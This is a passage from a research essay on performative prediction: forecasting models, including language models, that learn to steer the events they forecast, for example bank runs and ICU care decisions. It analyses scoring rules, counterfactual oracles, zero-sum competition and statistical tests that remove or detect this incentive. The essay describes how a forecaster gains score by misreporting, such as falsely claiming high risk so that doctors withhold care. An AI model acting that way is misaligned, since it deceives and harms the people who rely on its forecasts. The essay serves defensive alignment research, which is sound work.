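*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) trains a model in a toy environment where its predictions affect a decision-maker's choice. But the gradient passes directly through that choice, so training supplies the effect of a small change in the prediction, and the model doesn't have to find it by comparing reports.

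A decisive experiment would give the same forecaster a slope and a threshold with equal total effects. Researchers could write thousands of briefings about imaginary banks and have a language model report the probability of a run. A simulator would then draw the outcome, using one of three response functions:

| Version | Chance of a run after report p | Best report | Gain over an honest 60% | Forecasts until signal equals noise, width 5 points | The same, width 2.5 points |
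|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.6 | 60% | 0 | none | none |
| Slope | 0.48 + 0.2p | 63.3% | 0.0007 | 4,200 | 11,400 |
| Threshold | 0.6 up to p = 0.75, then 0.8 | 80% | 0.08 | 86,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

In both versions with influence, the chance of a run rises by 20 percentage points as the report goes from 0 to 100 percent, and an honest report of 60 percent is accurate. The forecaster can gain about 120 times as much reward by using the threshold as by using the slope. If it learned to use the slope but not the threshold, a weaker incentive couldn't be the reason.

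The main prediction is that halving the width of the reports would prevent the forecaster from learning the threshold but not the slope. Lowering the threshold to 70 percent would be a further check, since the forecaster should then learn the threshold first at a width of 5 points. Researchers could vary the width by changing the sampling temperature, but they would have to keep measuring it during training. They would also need to count how often the untrained model reports more than 75 percent, because the figures in the table assume normally distributed reports.

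A simulated week, unlike a real one, can be run several times, so each of the model's answers to a question could have its own outcome. Subtracting the group's average score would then not cancel the answers' influence. The researchers should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it produces overconfidence by itself.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns of a drift toward extreme forecasts. This drift might by itself carry some reports past 75 percent, and the forecaster would then discover the threshold by accident, through a fault in training unrelated to readers. The version without influence would measure the drift.

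Another version of the experiment could let the model influence the outcome by including a particular phrase in its forecast. Before the main training, researchers would teach one model to include the phrase in one forecast out of 100 and another to include it in one out of 1,000, then compare how long each took to adopt it. If the softmax calculation is right, the second model should take about ten times as long.

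Foresight needs a separate test, and Højmark and colleagues' method would suit it. One copy of the forecaster would read documents describing depositors who panic at any forecast above 75 percent, and the other would read documents saying that nobody sees the forecasts. Both would then answer the same questions. If the first copy reported 80 percent where the second reported 60, before either had received any reward in the simulator, the counts in the table would no longer measure how long a forecaster takes to reach the threshold.

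## Ways to remove the incentive and to measure the influence

Narrowing the range of a forecaster's reports can keep them from reaching a distant threshold, but the forecaster still learns to exploit an influence slope, only more slowly, because the average training update still contains the steering term. Training with the outcome held fixed removes that term from the update, but a forecaster that reasons about its score would still have an incentive to steer the outcome. Other measures change the score itself to remove one of the term's two factors, either the influence slope or the forecaster's stake in the outcome.

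### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

The most direct way to remove the slope is to score only forecasts without readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which works like this:

1. The oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, writes its forecast.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the forecast, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome.
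3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the forecast.

A forecast can therefore earn a score only when it has had no effect. This works against all-or-nothing influence as well as marginal influence, since even the sentence "withdraw your money today" does nothing if no depositor sees it.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast that allowed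 for its own effect would be 10.5.

For warnings, the hidden forecast is often more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer.

Scoring only the forecasts that are really erased requires many questions. If one forecast in 20 goes unread, 10,000 scored forecasts require 200,000 questions. People must also behave normally after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

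Training on questions that have already resolved is an easier way to remove the marginal incentive to influence outcomes, but *Joint Scoring Rules* lists it among the ways steering could still arise. A model trained only on the past might generalise to steering outcomes once people read its forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a short list of approved answers. If the list contains only whole percentages, the oracle cannot influence depositors through its wording, but they can still respond to the number, whether gradually or at a threshold.

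### Scoring rules with a smaller distortion

A developer who wants to score published forecasts can choose a rule that makes the stake small compared with the penalty for inaccuracy. Write w(p) for the stake at a report of p. For any smooth proper score, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × w(p)/w′(p)

Under the Brier score, w(p)/w′(p) is p − ½, which gives the earlier formula for the misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use an exponential stake, w(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K at every report. A large enough K therefore makes the misreport as small as the developer likes.

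The drawback is that the score penalizes misreports far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the misreport within one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.1, K has to be 10. The score then penalizes a small misreport about 150 times as heavily near 75 percent as near 25 percent. For a slope of 0.6, K has to be 60, and the ratio is about 10 trillion. A model trained on such a score would learn almost nothing from questions whose probabilities fall where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect. For a given slope, the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

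Exponential rules also score some honest reports higher than others. For the bank where 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true, the rule above gives the best score near 90 percent, while the reversed rule, w(p) = −e^(−Kp), gives it near 10 percent. The developer would at least know whether the forecaster prefers high or low reports, but a forecaster with foresight would still have a reason to bring about one future over another. The guarantee also requires a limit on the slope, so it doesn't cover sharp thresholds.

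Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the stake in a different way. Of the two parts of the expected Brier loss, only the event's unpredictability, f(p)(1 − f(p)), rewards steering. If the same forecast applies to several independent outcomes, a developer can estimate the unpredictability and subtract it. With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their formula simplifies to a penalty of

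(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

The average penalty is (f(p) − p)², which depends only on the size of the misreport. Suppose a newspaper publishes a 60 percent chance of a run for each of two similar banks, and 60 percent is the true probability for each. The penalty is 0.16 if both suffer a run, 0.36 if neither does and −0.24 if only one does, which averages to zero. Every honest forecast has an average penalty of zero, however predictable the event, so neither a slope nor a threshold in f gives the forecaster a reason to misreport.

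However, many important events happen only once, and two banks are never exactly alike. If their probabilities are 40 and 80 percent, a shared forecast of 60 percent has an average penalty of −0.04, so the forecaster would gain by making the banks differ more.

Chan suggested paying the forecaster a constant amount and penalising it when an audit finds a misreport. This also removes the forecaster's stake in the outcome, but the auditor needs a way to recognise the true probability. Chan also notes that it's unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

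### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can say what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, instead of forecasting what will happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios. Boeken and colleagues show that such *conditional forecasts* remove the direct influence if the forecast affects the event only through the response and no hidden factor affects both the response and the event.

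*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death exceeds 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No single forecast can be accurate, because a forecast of 70 percent or less leaves the risk at 90 percent and a higher one lowers it to 20 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, so the patient doesn't get the extra care. An honest forecaster could instead report both conditional risks, 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it, and doctors who saw them would give the care.

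The forecaster can still gain by influencing the decision. With honest forecasts, the patient gets the extra care and the forecaster's average Brier score is −0.16. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95 percent, the doctors withhold the care, and its honest forecast of a 90 percent risk without it scores an average of −0.09. Nobody checks the false forecast, because the patient never gets the extra care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

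The hospital could choose treatments partly at random and give extra weight to scores from rarely chosen ones. This would reward honest forecasts, but it would mean denying some patients care they need. The hospital could also pay the forecaster according to how well patients do, plus a small accuracy score, as Boeken and colleagues propose, but it would then have to put a number on everything it cares about.

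Conditional forecasts suit events that depend on one decision-maker, but they help less when the outcome depends on a crowd, which is where smooth influence is most likely. The newspaper would have to make a separate forecast for each possible level of withdrawals to remove its influence on a bank run, and that level almost determines whether the bank fails.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

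*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the stake by making two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' scores on the same outcome. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's stake in the event becomes

(2p₁ − 1) − (2p₂ − 1) = 2(p₁ − p₂)

If they agree, both score zero whether or not the event happens, so neither can gain by making it more predictable.

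Suppose the hospital's doctors consider only the most favourable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster claims a 95 percent risk with extra care, the other can report the true risk of 20 percent. The doctors then give the care, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.56 on average. If one forecaster instead claims that patients do well without the care, the other can report the true risk of 90 percent and win without having to change the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would have chosen with full knowledge, and the forecasts for that action are honest. It also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this for every decision-maker. Developers are therefore unlikely to get this protection by accident.

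The paper tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the model became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because it learned to influence the choice. It became less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

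A second experiment started with models that had already learned to influence the choice. The most effective remedy was competition between two slightly different versions of the model, created by randomly switching off parts of the network. Competition reduced the behaviour faster than removing the incentive from training did.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same things. If the true probability is 60 percent and a less informed rival reports 55, an honest forecaster's stake is 0.1, compared with 0.2 without a rival. The stake is also 0.2 if the rival always reports 50 percent, and it rises to 0.4 if the rival reports 40. Copies of one model would mostly share their knowledge, and the simulation suggests that small disagreements do little harm. It is not yet known whether zero-sum scoring can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information.

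Competition can also help by dividing the audience. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows that as more firms share the same total influence, their predictions approach a stable point. In the example of the bank with a slope of 0.6, a single forecaster moved its report from 60 to 100 percent. If ten newspapers shared that forecaster's readers equally and each maximised its own Brier score, their reports would settle at about 62 percent. If all ten used one model trained on their combined score, the reports would go to 100 percent again.

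### When a group of answers shares one outcome

Ordinary training can produce a similar cancellation without anyone intending it. The calculation that follows is an original derivation, not a published result.

Suppose a model answers a question several times, the newspaper prints one of the answers, and the developer scores them all against the outcome that follows. As in group relative policy optimization, the baseline is the group's average score. If p̄ is the average report, an answer p beats the baseline by

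2y(p − p̄) − (p² − average squared report)

The outcome y appears only in the first part, so the printed answer's stake is 2(p − p̄), twice its distance from the group's average, instead of 2p − 1. This stake is small when the answers are close together. When they also fall evenly on both sides of the average, the pushes from high and low printed answers cancel, so the steering term is zero to first order.

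The bank with a slope of 0.6 is an example of this cancellation. The model answers 55 and 65 percent, and the newspaper prints one of them at random. If it prints 65, the chance of a run is 63 percent, and the answer of 65 scores better than 55 by 0.006. If it prints 55, the chance is 57 percent, and the answer of 65 scores worse by 0.006. On average, training favours neither answer. In the earlier comparison, where each answer had a separate outcome, 65 scored better by 0.012.

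Subtracting a shared baseline also removes luck that affects every answer alike. For an honest forecast of 60 percent with a width of 5 points, this luck added noise with a standard deviation of 1.96 to each update, and the other source of noise had a standard deviation of 1.70. A large group's baseline removes only the shared luck, which cuts the variance by 57 percent. With a width of 1 point, it cuts the variance by 97 percent. Developers therefore have a reason to use a shared baseline even if they have never considered steering.

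The cancellation fails completely if each answer has its own outcome, because the baseline then no longer changes with the printed answer's event. This could happen in a simulator, or if the developer showed different answers to separate audiences.

A shared baseline can also fail if the answers differ widely. Suppose seven answers say 60 percent and one says 80, and any printed report above 75 percent raises the chance of a run from 60 to 80 percent. The 80 beats the others by 0.04 when the newspaper prints it, and loses by 0.04 when the newspaper prints a 60. If the newspaper picks at random and the developer trains on all eight answers, the losses outweigh the gains and the 80 becomes rarer. But if the newspaper always prints the most confident answer, the 80 wins every time it appears and training reinforces it. Training only on the printed answer would also favour the 80, because the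 developer would never count its losses. A shared baseline therefore protects best when the newspaper prints an answer at random.

### Measuring a slope

To measure the influence slope, a developer has to change the forecast for reasons unrelated to the bank. Checking whether high forecasts precede more runs won't reveal the slope. A good forecaster gives high forecasts to shaky banks, so high forecasts should precede more runs even if nobody reads the forecasts.

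The simplest test adds or subtracts 5 percentage points at random before publication, then compares how often the event happens in the two groups. If the honest forecast is 60 percent and the slope is 0.1, runs happen in 60.5 percent of one group and 59.5 percent of the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs

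(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² ≈ 38,000 cases per group

where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, developed a test of this kind for yes-or-no predictions. It assigns predictions at random while the developer is still collecting data, so it can detect influence before there is a model to deploy. Their formula gives about 18,400 cases per group for the example above. With that many cases, the expected difference just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. They call settings with too few available cases "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to detect very small effects.

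Their simplest test also assumes that predictions have the same effect on everyone. If forecasts make runs more likely at some banks and less likely at others, the average effect may be zero. The developer would then have to test each kind of bank separately.

Sampling can provide the random changes without a separate intervention. If a model's answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and the newspaper prints one at random, the developer can compare outcomes after higher and lower answers. For the slope of 0.1, this comparison needs little more than half as many forecasts as a policy gradient with a fixed baseline, so the developer can detect influence somewhat before the training signal becomes clear. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for calculating confidence intervals for estimates made while predictions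 are changing their own targets.

Large effects are much easier to measure. In *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), 85 people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks. When the extension swapped the first two Google results, the share of clicks on the result that had been first fell from 43 to 24 percent. Fewer than 100 searches per group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

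The search experiment assumed that rearranging one page didn't change how people responded to later pages. To make this plausible, the extension kept its changes small and showed the same arrangement if someone repeated a search. Forecasts about banks could easily violate this assumption, since alarm about one bank may spread to another. Randomising individual forecasts would also miss influence through the newspaper's reputation. To measure that, the developer would have to keep a changed policy in place for months in some regions and compare them with other regions, which leaves far fewer independent cases.

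### Searching for levers

A test near the usual report measures influence only near that report. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change that any of its available actions could cause, so testing one action gives only a lower bound. They also prove that a firm with low performative power has little to gain from steering. A test near the usual report cannot show that performative power is low, however, because an untested report may have a larger effect.

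The table shows this for a forecast of 60 percent. The threshold is 75 percent, and crossing it raises the chance of a run from 60 to 80 percent.

| Influence | Reports compared | Difference in runs | Cases per group for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.1 | 55 and 65 percent | 1 point | 38,000 |
| Slope of 0.1 | 40 and 80 percent | 4 points | 2,300 |
| Slope of 0.6 | 55 and 65 percent | 6 points | 1,000 |
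| Threshold | 55 and 65 percent | 0 | no number is enough |
| Threshold | 60 and 80 percent | 20 points | 80 |

A threshold can be far easier to detect than a gentle slope once someone tries a report that crosses it. Testing a few widely spaced reported probabilities would find most large thresholds.

Phrases are harder to test because there are so many of them. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate sentences, one of which raises the chance of a run from 60 to 80 percent. Each of the 1,000 tests could give a false alarm, so the developer has to use a stricter significance level. Each sentence then needs about 240 cases, for a total of 240,000. Testing every combination of three sentences would require far too many cases to be practical.

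The developer therefore needs some idea of where to look. Shared rules, such as a regulator's trigger for freezing withdrawals or the hospital's 70 percent cutoff, are a good place to start, because someone has usually written them down. The developer could also use a language model to simulate readers and suggest wording that might alarm them, then test the most promising suggestions on people.

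Testing whether a forecast influences its outcome by showing it to real readers can cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For example, a false forecast of an 80 percent chance of a bank run might cause a run on a healthy bank. Showing the forecast to only a few depositors would be safer, but it could miss the effect, because depositors run partly when they expect others to run. A simulated audience avoids the danger, but simulated depositors may have different thresholds for withdrawing their money than real ones.
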